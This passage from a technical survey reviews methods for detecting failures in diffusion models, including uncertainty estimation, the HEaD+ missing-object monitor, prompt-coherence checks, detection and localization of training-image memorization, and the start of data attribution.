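*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary, 2025) tested ways to detect sets of measurements that break a known rule, for example that the third number must be the sum of the first two. Scores similar to trajectory variance were not effective. The method that worked was to pass the finished series through one final denoising step of a diffusion model and measure how much the series changed. In this example, a series can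 be unusual without being wrong, since 21, 22 and 43 obey the rule even if the training data never went above 20.

### Uncertainty from repeated estimates

A more traditional approach is to repeat an estimate several times and see how much the results differ. The differences can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. In the two-value example at $a_t = 0.1$, even a perfect network can't determine whether 0.2 came from +1 or −1. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, such as the exact position of a steep boundary.

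Engineers can estimate the second kind of uncertainty with an ensemble, training several networks from different random starting weights and comparing their outputs, but this multiplies the computation needed for training. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and randomly switches off parts of it on each pass. The network must have been trained with dropout, which is uncommon for diffusion models, and the user must generate every image several times. BayesDiff needs less computation because it treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, and it produces a pixel-by-pixel map of uncertainty. De Vita and Belagiannis (2024), in *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, object that BayesDiff still takes many network passes and produces its map only for the finished image.

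Their own method gives a map during generation and needs no extra training. At a chosen step it computes the predicted clean image, adds fresh noise to it $M$ times to make $M$ versions of the current state, and runs the network on each one. The uncertainty at each pixel is the variance of the resulting noise estimates:

$$U_t = \text{Var}\left(\hat{e}(x_t^{1}),\,\ldots,\,\hat{e}(x_t^{M})\right)$$

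Running five versions at each of 50 steps adds 250 network passes to a generation that would otherwise take 50. De Vita and Belagiannis report that on ImageNet the total uncertainty filters out low-quality images better than earlier methods and with fewer passes. They also feed the uncertainty map back into the sampler, which improves the FID.

A bright patch on such a map marks pixels where the noise estimate depends heavily on the exact noise. It may mark an artefact or fine detail that is hard to reconstruct.

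The world-model study compares whole runs instead. It fixes the past and the action, generates the next moment from several seeds and measures how much the results differ. Where they differ, longer predictions will diverge. The study treats this as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but even a perfect model's results would differ if more than one next moment were really possible.

### Unsettled words in text diffusion

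Uncertainty methods for images, such as those of Jazbec and colleagues (2025), usually don't carry over directly to text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the intermediate states of a text diffusion model are guesses at words, and a small numerical change can alter the meaning completely. "Hallucination" also means something different for text, where it refers to a false or unsupported statement that may be written in ordinary English.

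Many text diffusion models start with a row of blanks. At each denoising step the model estimates a probability for every possible word in every position, fills in the positions where it is most confident, and sometimes blanks a word out again. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared several signals from this process:

- the number of times the leading candidate for a position changes
- the number of words that the model blanks out again
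- the number of network passes it needs
- the difference in meaning between intermediate versions and the final answer
- the probability of each word at the moment the model fixes it

Each signal's score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves when a user rejects the most uncertain ones, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is ideal. On the model LLaDA-1.5, the average scores across eight datasets were 0.17 for changes of leading candidate, 0.33 for the probability at fixing, and 0.36 for KLE, a method that generates several complete answers and compares them. Combining the probability at fixing with the difference in meaning scored close to the best methods that generate several answers, with about a hundredth of their added computing time.

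Scores varied widely around these averages. The probability at fixing scored 0.47 on multiple-choice questions but only 0.18 on summaries of news articles. Counting changes of candidate scored 0.02 on the same multiple-choice questions, because the model answered in a single step and had no earlier guesses to change. Trajectory variance is similarly limited in image models that run in four steps, because there are few earlier guesses to compare.

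Detectors that learn from labelled examples do better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeMTS*, recorded how uncertain the model was about every position at every step. They measured this by entropy, which is high when the probability spreads over many words:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on the full denoising record, using labels from another language model that compared each response with the right answer. On three question-answering datasets, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.873 for LLaDA and 0.874 for another model, Dream. DynHD, an earlier detector that also uses the denoising record, reached about 0.84 on both models. The best detector that ignored the record reached 0.632 for LLaDA and 0.698 for Dream. But when Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on one dataset and tested it on another, its average fell to 0.735, so part of what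 it had learned was specific to a kind of question.

Some wrong answers are also harder to detect than others. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorts them into "Flickering" and "Ghost" hallucinations and tests a detector that uses only when the model fixed the answer's words and how its confidence changed. The detector's AUC for Ghost hallucinations was between 0.60 and 0.79. On LLaDA, it was about 0.1 lower than for Flickering hallucinations on all three datasets. On Dream, it was also lower, but only one of the three differences was statistically significant. A model can reach a wrong answer with little visible instability, so a stable run is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

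### Which alternatives competed

These signals are accurate for narrow data and known types of error, but less so when images vary a lot or the error becomes fixed early in denoising. They are often useful because a user can discard unstable samples and a system can correct some of them. Sobieski and colleagues tested their correction on reconstructions of simulated low-dose brain scans. A program that looked for bleeding scored 0.27 on the uncorrected reconstructions, 0.31 on the corrected ones and 0.38 on the true scans.

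The signals differ in causal relevance. Lowering the local intrinsic dimension changed the number of malformed hands, which is experimental support for a causal role, but trajectory variance has no such support. In the toy data, the network's smoothed boundary produces both the bad sample and the unsteady predictions, so the variance there accompanies the bad sample without causing it.

All of these signals are limited as indicators of what the model generates. In the two-value data, the uncertainty about the outcome is $1 - \hat{x}_0^2$. At $a_t = 0.9$ this is about 0.09 for both a state of 0.2, which leads to white, and a state of −0.2, which leads to black, so it doesn't identify the outcome. It also doesn't identify the possible values, since a quite different pair could produce the same variance.

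A map can also show where the instability is. Sobieski and colleagues overlaid the gradient of their score on generated hands and found that, for part of the run, it concentrated on the malformed areas. A user can easily see from this that something there is unstable, but not that the alternatives were five fingers and six.

Finding the alternatives requires generating them. Li and Chen describe an experiment by Georgiev and colleagues (2023), who restarted generation from intermediate states and counted how often the new images shared a feature with the original. Applied to a hand, this could show that most continuations from step 20 have five fingers and the rest have six. That would be a proper contrast, but it would require many extra generations and a person or classifier to count fingers. It would also show when the number of fingers became fixed, though not what in the state at step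 20 favoured six.

That last question has a complete answer for the two-value data, because when no noise is added during denoising, the output is white whenever the starting number is above zero. For a real picture, the corresponding boundary lies in a space with thousands of dimensions, and nobody can describe it in words. Ban and Wang's transplanted noise patches come closest to such a description, since they link an object to a particular region of the starting noise.

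Text diffusion has an advantage here because its intermediate guesses are already words. Suppose the leading candidates for one position over four steps are "Lyon", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Lyon". The usual score counts two changes and discards the names. Logging the names would let a reader see that the model had switched between Lyon and Paris, with no extra computation. To learn why it settled on Lyon, the reader would still have to change something in the prompt or inside the model.

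## Checking the forming image against the prompt

A stable image can still omit an object named in the prompt, such as a dog. A monitor needs a coherence signal to catch such omissions. This signal measures agreement between the forming image and the prompt or between successive steps. HEaD+, the detector that Betti and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion, checks the image against the prompt one object at a time.

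### How HEaD+ decides to restart

HEaD+ makes a single check partway through a run:

1. During the first denoising steps, the language model GPT-3.5 extracts the physical objects from the prompt, such as "dog", "airplane" and "car".
2. At a chosen step, HEaD+ saves the attention map for each object's word and decodes the predicted clean image.
3. A separate network predicts, for each object, whether it will be in the finished picture. Besides the attention map, it uses features of the predicted clean image and of the object's name. These features come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
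4. If the network expects every object to appear, the run continues. Otherwise HEaD+ stops it and starts again from another seed.

To train the network, Betti and colleagues made a dataset called InsideGen. They ran 4,100 prompts, each with up to seven objects, with 11 seeds per prompt, which gave about 45,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. They saved the attention maps and predicted clean images at 18 steps. OWLv2, a detector that can search a picture for any named object, then labelled each object as present or missing.

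"Missing" therefore means that OWLv2 didn't find the object. The success rates given earlier for four-object prompts are based on these labels. Betti and colleagues also used OWLv2 to grade the pictures that HEaD+ selected, so a consistent error by OWLv2 could affect both the monitor and its score.

They also tested the network with some inputs removed. At step 25 of 50, it flagged 76.95% of missing objects with all inputs, 74.84% without the attention maps, and 62.35% without the predicted clean image. The monitor mostly works by recognising named objects in an early version of the picture.

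### How often the monitor is right

An earlier check saves more time but misses more errors:

| Step of the check (of 50) | Missing objects flagged | Present objects passed | Simulated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.16% | 90.22% | 37.73% |
| 10 | 58.37% | 90.09% | 30.03% |
| 14 | 61.65% | 93.42% | 32.91% |
| 20 | 65.43% | 94.81% | 26.85% |
| 25 | 76.95% | 93.40% | 14.18% |

Betti and colleagues call the third column recall. It is measured per object, and the rate is lower for a run with several objects. A run with four objects continues only if all four pass. If the errors are independent, this happens at step 25 for about 76% of complete pictures ($0.934^4$), and the monitor wrongly stops the other 24%.

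Betti and colleagues don't report precision, the share of stopped runs that really would have been incomplete, but their figures allow an estimate. If every incomplete picture lacks exactly one of its four objects, the monitor stops about 81% of incomplete runs. For Stable Diffusion 2, which completes 30.61% of four-object pictures, about 89% of the stops would be correct. If the monitor had the same error rates on a generator that completes 90% of its pictures, only about 27% of the stops would be correct, and most restarts would discard a run that would have produced a complete picture.

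The time savings, up to 32% according to the paper's abstract, come from a simulation that keeps starting new runs until one produces a complete picture. The simulation overstates the savings by treating every object in an incomplete picture as missing when it calculates the chance of a flag. It also understates them by counting a full run's time for good runs that the monitor stops early. Correcting both errors, again assuming one missing object per incomplete picture, reduces the saving from about 38% to 23% at step 5 and from 14% to 10% at step 25.

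The other headline result, a 6–8% improvement in complete pictures with four objects, is a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the share of pictures with at least four of the five objects named in the test prompt. For TokenCompose, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, that share rose from 28.81% to 35.33%. The share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures with all five objects rose only from 0.88% to 1.78%. These gains came from checks at step 25 with up to five restarts, a setting in which the simulated time saving is only 14%.

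In this comparison, adjusting the latent during the run worked better than restarting. Attend-and-Excite, which makes such adjustments to strengthen neglected words, produced at least four objects in 28.01% of pictures, compared with 19.53% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HEaD+.

Selecting pictures for one property can make another worse. Betti and colleagues tried prompts that placed one object above, below or beside another. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, restarting generation whenever an object seemed to be missing raised the share of pictures with both objects from 39.6% to 60.2%, but the share of those pictures with the right arrangement fell from 48.5% to 33.2%. The other two generators showed no comparable fall. Adding a module that predicts each object's position raised the share with the right arrangement on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 55.2%.

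### Monitoring newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 date from 2022. The newest generator in the HEaD+ tests was PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. Its share of pictures with at least four of five objects rose from 42.80% to 51.65%. This is encouraging because the detector was trained only on Stable Diffusion, but PixArt-α is no longer a leading system either.

Current generators make fewer mistakes, but how many fewer varies by system. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compared four of them on 48 hard prompts. FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro left an average of 0.5 requirements per prompt unmet, while Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 left 1.4. The widest gap was on a prompt for a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools, where FLUX.2 scored 93.2 out of 100 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 3.6.

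*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested counting in five commercial systems and two open models and found that performance fell sharply as the requested number of objects rose. All seven were weak above 50 objects. HEaD+ would miss most of these errors because it predicts whether an object is present, not how many copies there are.

In his doctoral thesis, *Active Evaluation for Generative AI* (2026), Betti notes that stopping early saves less on models that need only a few steps. The method also needs the model's latents and attention maps, which a company may not share. Betti leaves open whether the detector would work on proprietary generators.

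Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, monitored the newer open models FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, along with the older Stable Diffusion XL. Their small network uses only the attention maps at step 5 of 25 to predict how the finished picture will score on ImageReward, a model trained to imitate human preferences. They trained the network on 15,000 captions and tested it on 5,000 others.

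At step 5, the network separated pictures above the median score from those below it with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the generator. At step 1, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.67. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Cui and colleagues chose test pictures with a wide spread of scores, which makes good and bad pictures easier to tell apart. The predictions agreed with human preferences 74% of the time.

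The practical benefit is mostly speed. To choose among 10 seeds, a user can run each for a few steps and finish only the most promising one. This took 43 seconds instead of 147. Choosing a seed this way rather than at random raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.1-dev.

Diffusion Probe gives less information about the error than HEaD+. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the attention map for "building blocks" was scattered across the picture, and the blocks never appeared. When a model drew too few copies of an object, attention typically collapsed onto one region. Diffusion Probe's network reduces these patterns to a single quality score, so a user learns that the picture will probably be poor, but not that the blocks will be missing.

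Some early checks need no additional trained network. *HiddenObjects* (2026) uses one for inpainting, in which a model adds an object to a chosen part of an existing image. At the second denoising step, it compares the noise estimates with and without the prompt, and continues only if they differ enough. The check sent 34% of all locations on for full generation, and kept 80.4% of the locations where the object would appear. It uses the text-conditional noise prediction, which the sampler needs anyway.

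A fixed checkpoint may suit some runs better than others. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) found that several measures of video quality become predictable within about 10 steps, but that the timing varies between videos. Its detector therefore tracks how the predicted score changes. For example, it rejects a run when the score is low and has barely changed for several steps.

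### Two other uses of "coherence"

Two other methods have "coherence" in their names but don't report whether a picture matches its prompt. *Towards Transformer-Based Aligned Generation with Self-Coherence Guidance* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first, Self-Coherence Guidance, which is designed for cases where a model puts colours or styles on the wrong object. For example, a model given "a blue balloon and an orange bench" may draw both objects but swap their colours.

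The method finds the balloon's location from the attention map for "balloon" at the previous step, using a clustering algorithm to split the map into balloon and background. It then strengthens the attention to "blue" in the balloon region:

$$\hat{A}_{p,\text{blue}} = \begin{cases} c\,A_{p,\text{blue}} & \text{if position } p \text{ was in the balloon region} \\ A_{p,\text{blue}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

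Here $A_{p,\text{blue}}$ is the attention weight of "blue" at position $p$, and $c$ is 4 in the experiments. A separate model then answered questions about the pictures, such as whether they contained a blue balloon. On PixArt-α, the score for such prompts rose from 0.293 to 0.679. In a study, 50 participants chose the method's pictures over those of three alternatives 81% of the time.

The feedback changes the colours, so it passes the test of causal relevance for the corrected run. However, it produces no message for the user, and it relies on the model to draw the objects. If the balloon were missing, the clustering would still split the map in two, and the method would strengthen "blue" in a region with no balloon.

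In coherence-aware diffusion, "coherence" means how well a caption in the training data fits its image. Many captions collected from the web describe their images badly, and developers usually discard the worst pairs. Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024), in *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, kept them and gave the network each pair's coherence score, from 0 to 1, as an extra input. For text captions, a CLIP-type model supplied the score. The network learned to rely on captions with high scores and largely ignore those with low ones.

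At generation time, the user sets the score. With "an armchair in the shape of an avocado", lowering it from 1 first removes the avocado features and eventually the chair. The score can also replace the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat{e}_{\text{guided}} = \hat{e}_{1} + w\,(\hat{e}_{1} - \hat{e}_{0})$$

where $\hat{e}_1$ and $\hat{e}_0$ are the noise estimates for the same prompt with the score at 1 and 0, and $w$ sets the strength. In a study with 36 users, people preferred the method's images for quality 95% of the time and for their match with the prompt 89% of the time.

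This score is a setting that causally affects the picture, whereas HEaD+ is closer to a measurement. If a user sets the score to 1 and the avocado is missing, the score is still 1, so it would fail the accuracy test as a measure of how well the picture turned out.

### What "a bad seed" explains

HEaD+ passes more of the five tests than a general quality score does. It supports a message such as "the dog will probably be missing", which has the right content and is easy to read. The message is useful when another seed would work, and its accuracy is known for a few older generators. But HEaD+ fails on causal relevance, because nobody has shown that the features it detects make the dog disappear. Its prediction also comes from a separately trained network with 12 attention blocks, so an engineer who wants to know why it predicts a missing dog must explain a second network.

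When HEaD+ restarts a run, it implies that the seed was bad, which is a reasonable explanation for simple prompts. *Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2024), which described the first version of the detector, used 900 prompts that each paired an animal with an object. Stable Diffusion 2 drew both in 59% of the pictures. Every prompt succeeded with at least one of 12 seeds, and 98.4% succeeded with at least three, so the model could draw each pair and the seed determined whether it did. When prompts named four objects, about a fifth of them failed with all 11 seeds, which makes a bad seed a much less convincing explanation.

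According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), earlier research found that generation often succeeds only from sparse regions of the space of possible starting noise. This description fits the harder prompts better than the animal pairs, for which more than half of the pictures were complete.

Even correctly identifying a seed as bad explains little about why the image failed. If the only evidence that the seed is bad is the failed image, calling it bad just restates the failure.

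In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Denoising*, Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023) propose that some blocks of the starting noise tend to turn into particular content. In their account, a generation fails when these blocks are in the wrong places for the prompt. When they built starting noise from blocks known to produce a given object, the object tended to appear where they had put the blocks.

Ban and Wang, who moved such patches from one noise sample to another, found that the patches are statistical outliers and trained a detector to locate them before denoising starts. They also found that generation can fail when the pattern of patches doesn't match the prompt, so a seed that suits one prompt may not suit another. For example, noise with two suitable patches side by side might work for "a dog beside a car" but fail for "a dog above a car".

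The text encoder may also be at fault. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examined items that were missing from generated images, using Patchscopes to turn the encoder's internal vectors into descriptions. In 67% of cases the description was accurate, so the failure probably happened in the diffusion model. In the rest, the description was incomplete or wrong, which suggests that the encoder had not represented the item properly.

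*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) traces some omissions to the encoder's last stage. For a prompt like "Earth is a purple planet", the final vectors can lose information about "purple" that earlier layers still contain. Its method feeds vectors from those earlier layers into the denoising process.

Restarting with a new seed can't repair the encoding, because the encoder produces the same vectors for the same prompt whatever the seed. If another seed produces the missing item anyway, the user may blame the first seed for a problem that began in the encoder. To find out whether the seed or the encoding was responsible, an engineer could keep the seed and repair the encoding, or keep the encoding and replace one patch of noise. HEaD+ replaces all of the noise, so it can find a better picture without identifying what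 was wrong with the first one.

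## Detecting copying and tracing training images

For some prompts, Stable Diffusion returns nearly the same picture whatever the seed, because it is reproducing an image from its training data. Researchers call this memorization. It has legal consequences. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits in which artists call the model a "21st-century collage tool".

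Copying is also a good case in which to look for signals that explain a model's output. The user expected a new image and got a copy of a training image, so the contrast to explain is clear, and researchers can test whether a proposed cause makes the difference.

### The size of the prompt's pull

The best-known signal of copying is the size of the text-conditional noise prediction, the quantity that classifier-free guidance multiplies. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a memorized prompt must steer generation much more strongly than an ordinary one, because it produces the same picture from any starting noise. An ordinary prompt leaves much of the layout and colour to the starting noise, so it only has to adjust the picture already forming.

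To measure the pull at one step, they take the difference between the two noise estimates, square its values, add them up and take the square root. The detector averages the result over $T$ steps:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\hat{e}_{\text{prompt}}(x_t) - \hat{e}_{\text{blank}}(x_t)\right\|$$

If the difference had only two values, 0.3 and 0.4, its size would be 0.5.

The test used 500 prompts that the researcher Ryan Webster had found to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1. Another 2,000 prompts, from image captions, a prompt-sharing site and random strings, were assumed not to be memorized.

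| Images per prompt | Steps used | AUC | Memorized prompts caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.990 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| 32 | 10 | 0.999 | 98.8% | 15.0 |

An earlier approach detects memorized prompts by generating many images from each prompt and checking whether they are nearly identical. With 16 finished images per prompt, its better version reached an AUC of 0.934, detected 52.3% of memorized prompts and took about 40 seconds.

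Despite these very strong results, a service with few memorized prompts would still get mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers copying, among 100,000 prompts the one-step detector would flag 76 of the 100 memorized ones and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Even the slowest setting in the table would raise this to just 9%.

The labels are also less accurate than they seem. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) generated 20 images for each of 446 prompts from Webster's collection. Only 135 prompts reproduced their own training image even once. Some of the others copy a different image, or only part of one. Chen and colleagues object to scoring detectors by prompt, because a prompt that sometimes triggers copying can also produce a new image, and the detector then gets credit for wrongly flagging it. They labelled individual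 images by hand instead.

### Finding the trigger words

The detector shows that a prompt is pulling hard, but not which part of it is responsible. Wen and colleagues therefore computed a score for each word. Let $e_i$ be the vector that the text encoder outputs for word $i$, and let $L$ be the size of the pull at one step. If someone shifts $e_i$ by a small amount $\delta$, then $L$ changes by about $\nabla_{e_i}L \cdot \delta$. For a shift of fixed length, the largest possible drop in $L$ is therefore proportional to the length of the gradient. The word's score is that length, averaged over steps:

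$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\nabla_{e_i} L(x_t, e)\right\|$$

By the chain rule, the gradient equals $J_i^{T}u$, where $J_i$ describes how the noise estimate responds to the word's vector, and $u$ is the current direction of the pull. A word therefore scores high if changing its vector would strengthen or weaken the pull along that direction, but low if doing so would only change the pull's direction, even if that would change the picture.

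Wen and colleagues then edited the prompts. Changing the two top-scoring words largely stopped the copying, but it continued when they changed low-scoring words instead, even after they had renamed a play or removed an artist's name. Some triggers were symbols or trivial-looking words that a person would be unlikely to suspect.

This is much closer to an explanation than a risk score is. A service could tell a user, "This prompt is reproducing a training image, and changing these two words should give you a new one." The message gives the outcome and the alternative in terms anyone can understand, and the user can act on it. The edits to low-scoring words serve as a control, showing that not just any rewording would work.

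The evidence for the word test is thin. Wen and colleagues illustrate it with example pictures and give no success rate, so nobody knows how often the top two words are the right ones to change. A word that triggers copying in one prompt may also be unnecessary in another. The image service Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from recreating a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that other prompts can still produce the picture.

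They also adjusted the prompt's vectors before generating an image, until the pull at the first step fell below a target. In models they had deliberately made to memorize 200 images, this reduced copying and preserved the match with the prompt better than inserting random words did.

Wen and colleagues' adjustment did less well in a later test. For *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) assembled 458 prompts that each reliably make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy a single image. They measured copying with SSCD, a network that scores how closely two images match, and counted scores above 0.5 as copies. After the adjustment, the average similarity to the original output was still 0.51, with large variation. Lowering the pull is therefore an unreliable way to stop copying, at least when the adjustment covers only the first step.

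### What the encoder does with a trigger word

Kim and No also found that the word vectors themselves contribute surprisingly little. Stable Diffusion 1.4 always gives its network 77 text vectors. After the words comes an end marker, and the remaining places hold padding, which in this version consists of repeated end markers. Kim and No set different groups of vectors to zero and compared the new picture with the original copy:

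| Vectors set to zero | Similarity to the original copy |
|---|---|
| End marker | 0.95 |
| Words | 0.42 |
| Padding | 0.07 |
| End marker and padding | 0.04 |

Without the word vectors, the picture kept most of its structure. Without the padding, it became a different picture.

The encoder processes text from left to right, so each vector can draw on everything before it. Its developers trained it so that the vector at the end marker summarises the whole sentence. Each padding vector is nearly a copy of that summary, and a short prompt has dozens of them. Kim and No stopped nearly all the copying by padding with exclamation marks instead and setting the end marker's vector to zero, which cut the similarity to 0.08.

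This is consistent with the word test. Replacing a word before encoding changes the summary and all its copies, so the word does matter, but mainly through vectors at other positions. The per-word score leaves out this indirect effect because it takes the gradient with respect to the word's own vector after encoding. A gradient with respect to the encoder's input would include the effect and would match the edit a user makes.

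Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found a related pattern in the network's attention weights. When a prompt reproduced its own training image, the model put more attention on the end marker and padding than it did in other kinds of copying. When many captions shared a template, the model had overfitted to the shared words. Saying that two particular words trigger the copy may therefore describe template copying better than it describes a one-to-one match between a caption and an image.

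### Why copying strengthens the pull

Wen and colleagues justified their detector by intuition and experiment. Kim, Kim and Lee supplied a mathematical account, which assumes ideal noise estimates. They start by rewriting the pull as a difference between two predicted clean images, one made with the prompt and one without:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{prompt}} - \hat{x}_{\text{blank}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}\,\left(\hat{e}_{\text{prompt}} - \hat{e}_{\text{blank}}\right)$$

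A large pull at any step therefore means that the two predictions are far apart. At the first step, the state is pure noise, so the best prediction without a prompt is close to the average of all training images. If the model has learned a caption and its image well enough, the prediction with the prompt is already close to that image. The pull is then large, which is why the detector can work after one step.

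Guidance then exaggerates the difference. If $\mu$ is the average training image, $x^*$ the memorized one and $s$ the guidance scale, the guided prediction is approximately

$$\mu + s\,(x^* - \mu)$$

If a pixel's average is 0 and its memorized value is 1, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives a guided prediction of 7.5. The sampler moves the state in that direction, and the next unprompted estimate starts from the altered state. The prompt therefore indirectly affects the unprompted estimate too, and the two predictions gradually converge on the copy.

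As they converge, the distance between them shrinks, so close agreement late in a run doesn't rule out copying. A simplified version of Kim, Kim and Lee's model makes this concrete. Suppose the memorized image has a prior probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly the current state favours that image over the others, on a logarithmic scale. The gap between the two updated probabilities is

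$$G(\lambda) = \sigma(\lambda + 2.2) - \sigma(\lambda - 6.9)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At $\lambda = 0$ the gap is 0.90. It peaks at about 0.98 and falls to 0.006 by $\lambda = 12$, when both estimates are almost certain of the copy. At $\lambda = -8$ the gap is also tiny, 0.003, but there both estimates have almost ruled the copy out.

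For memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average distance between the two predictions followed this course, peaking early and then declining gradually, and it stayed above the average for other prompts for most of the run. At any single step, a larger distance means a larger pull, so the theory supports using the detector to measure a process that leads to copying. But the factor that links distance to pull changes from step to step, so the pull doesn't necessarily rise and fall with the distance, and a threshold chosen for one step may be wrong for another.

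### Copies of part of a picture

A model can copy a product photograph exactly except for the pattern on the product. Wen and colleagues' detector is weaker on such partial copies because it averages the copied region with the rest of the picture. When Chen and colleagues retested it on individual pictures, the one-step version detected 93.4% of full copies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 62.9% of partial ones.

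Their remedy uses the attention map of the end marker at the last denoising step. This map is normally dark, but in memorized pictures it is bright over the copied region. Weighting the pull by this map, with all 50 steps, raised the share of partial copies caught from 56.0% to 92.6%. The map is available only after the run has finished, so this version can't stop a copying run early.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, showed that the pull already contains a map of its own. Instead of adding up the squared differences, they kept one for each position:

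$$m_i = \left(\hat{e}_{\text{prompt},i} - \hat{e}_{\text{blank},i}\right)^2$$

They rescale the noise estimates, which leaves the map's pattern unchanged, and derive the map as an approximation to a difference in curvature. Curvature is high where the model allows a pixel almost no variation. High curvature alone doesn't indicate copying, since a request for "a black background" also fixes many pixels. Subtracting the curvature without the prompt removes much of the curvature due to ordinary image structure and leaves the part due to overlearning.

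They compared the maps with masks of the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images, and measured overlap as the area shared by map and mask divided by the total area the two cover. For partial copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the simple map scored 0.83, the full curvature version 0.90 and Chen and colleagues' attention map 0.75. Marking the whole image as copied would have scored 0.56. All the methods benefited from a threshold chosen on the test images.

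A map like this adds to the trigger words by showing which parts of a picture are copied. An illustrator could see that the sofa is a copy while the wall behind it is new, and replace only the sofa. But the method detects fixed pixels, and Kim and Lee say it doesn't capture a copied artistic style or a celebrity's likeness, where the pixels vary from picture to picture.

### Looking for the memory in the network

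If a few neurons caused the copying, an engineer could identify and remove them. Two papers reported finding small parts of a model that cause copying. *Finding NeMo* (2024) located "memorization neurons" in Stable Diffusion and stopped copying by switching them off. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) removed a small set of weights and concluded that memorization is stored in a small part of the model.

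In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether the edits had removed the memorized images by searching for new text vectors that would make the edited models reproduce them. After the neuron method, the original captions reproduced 20% of the memorized images, but the new vectors reproduced 99%. After the weight method, the figures were 0% and 72%.

To test whether the search was just writing the image into the text vectors, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on images the model hadn't memorized. It reproduced almost none of them. Forcing an arbitrary image out of the model took more than 500 search steps, compared with the 50 they allowed.

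They also started the search from 100 random points for a single image. Every search succeeded, and the resulting vectors remained scattered. Different vectors for the same image produced very different activity inside the network, and the removal methods picked out different weights for them, with about as little overlap as between different images. Retraining all the weights against many such triggers did work, and only 2% of the images came back afterward.

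Switching off the neurons that the earlier papers found usually stops the original caption from producing the copy, so they pass a causal test for that caption, but the image isn't stored in them. Similarly, finding the trigger word in one prompt doesn't rule out other triggers. A user who wants a new picture only needs to know which word to change in their prompt, but a company that has promised to delete a photograph needs to know that no trigger is left.

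### Evidence from newer models

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it has the largest public list of memorized prompts. When Ren and colleagues retested Wen and colleagues' detector with one image and one step, its AUC was 0.966 on version 1.4 but 0.922 on version 2.0. A detector based on attention in a single layer had higher AUCs, 0.993 on version 1.4 and 0.997 on version 2.0.

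Kim and Lee obtained an AUC of 0.997 on version 2.1, using the pull at the last step and four images per prompt. That result comes from a narrow sample, since about 85% of the known memorized prompts for version 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a flooring brand.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes almost no exact copies of its training images. Many researchers credit the removal of duplicate images from the training data. Kim and No argue that the main reason is the switch to a text encoder that doesn't pad prompts with end markers. Both the data and the encoder changed between the versions, so comparing the two models can't separate their effects.

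Kim and No add that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. Current generators like these have different text encoders and let words and image patches influence each other in both directions, so the detector's near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well it would work on them.

### Tracing a picture to its training data

A strong pull suggests the model is copying something, but doesn't identify the original. If the copy is exact, someone with access to the training data can search for the closest match. Most generated images have no such match, but they still depend on the training data. Researchers use data attribution to try to estimate which training examples most influenced a given output.

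The standard definition of influence is counterfactual. Let $m(D)$ measure how well a model trained on dataset $D$ fits a particular picture. The influence of a training example $z$ is the difference that including it makes:

$$I(z) = m(D) - m(D \setminus z)$$

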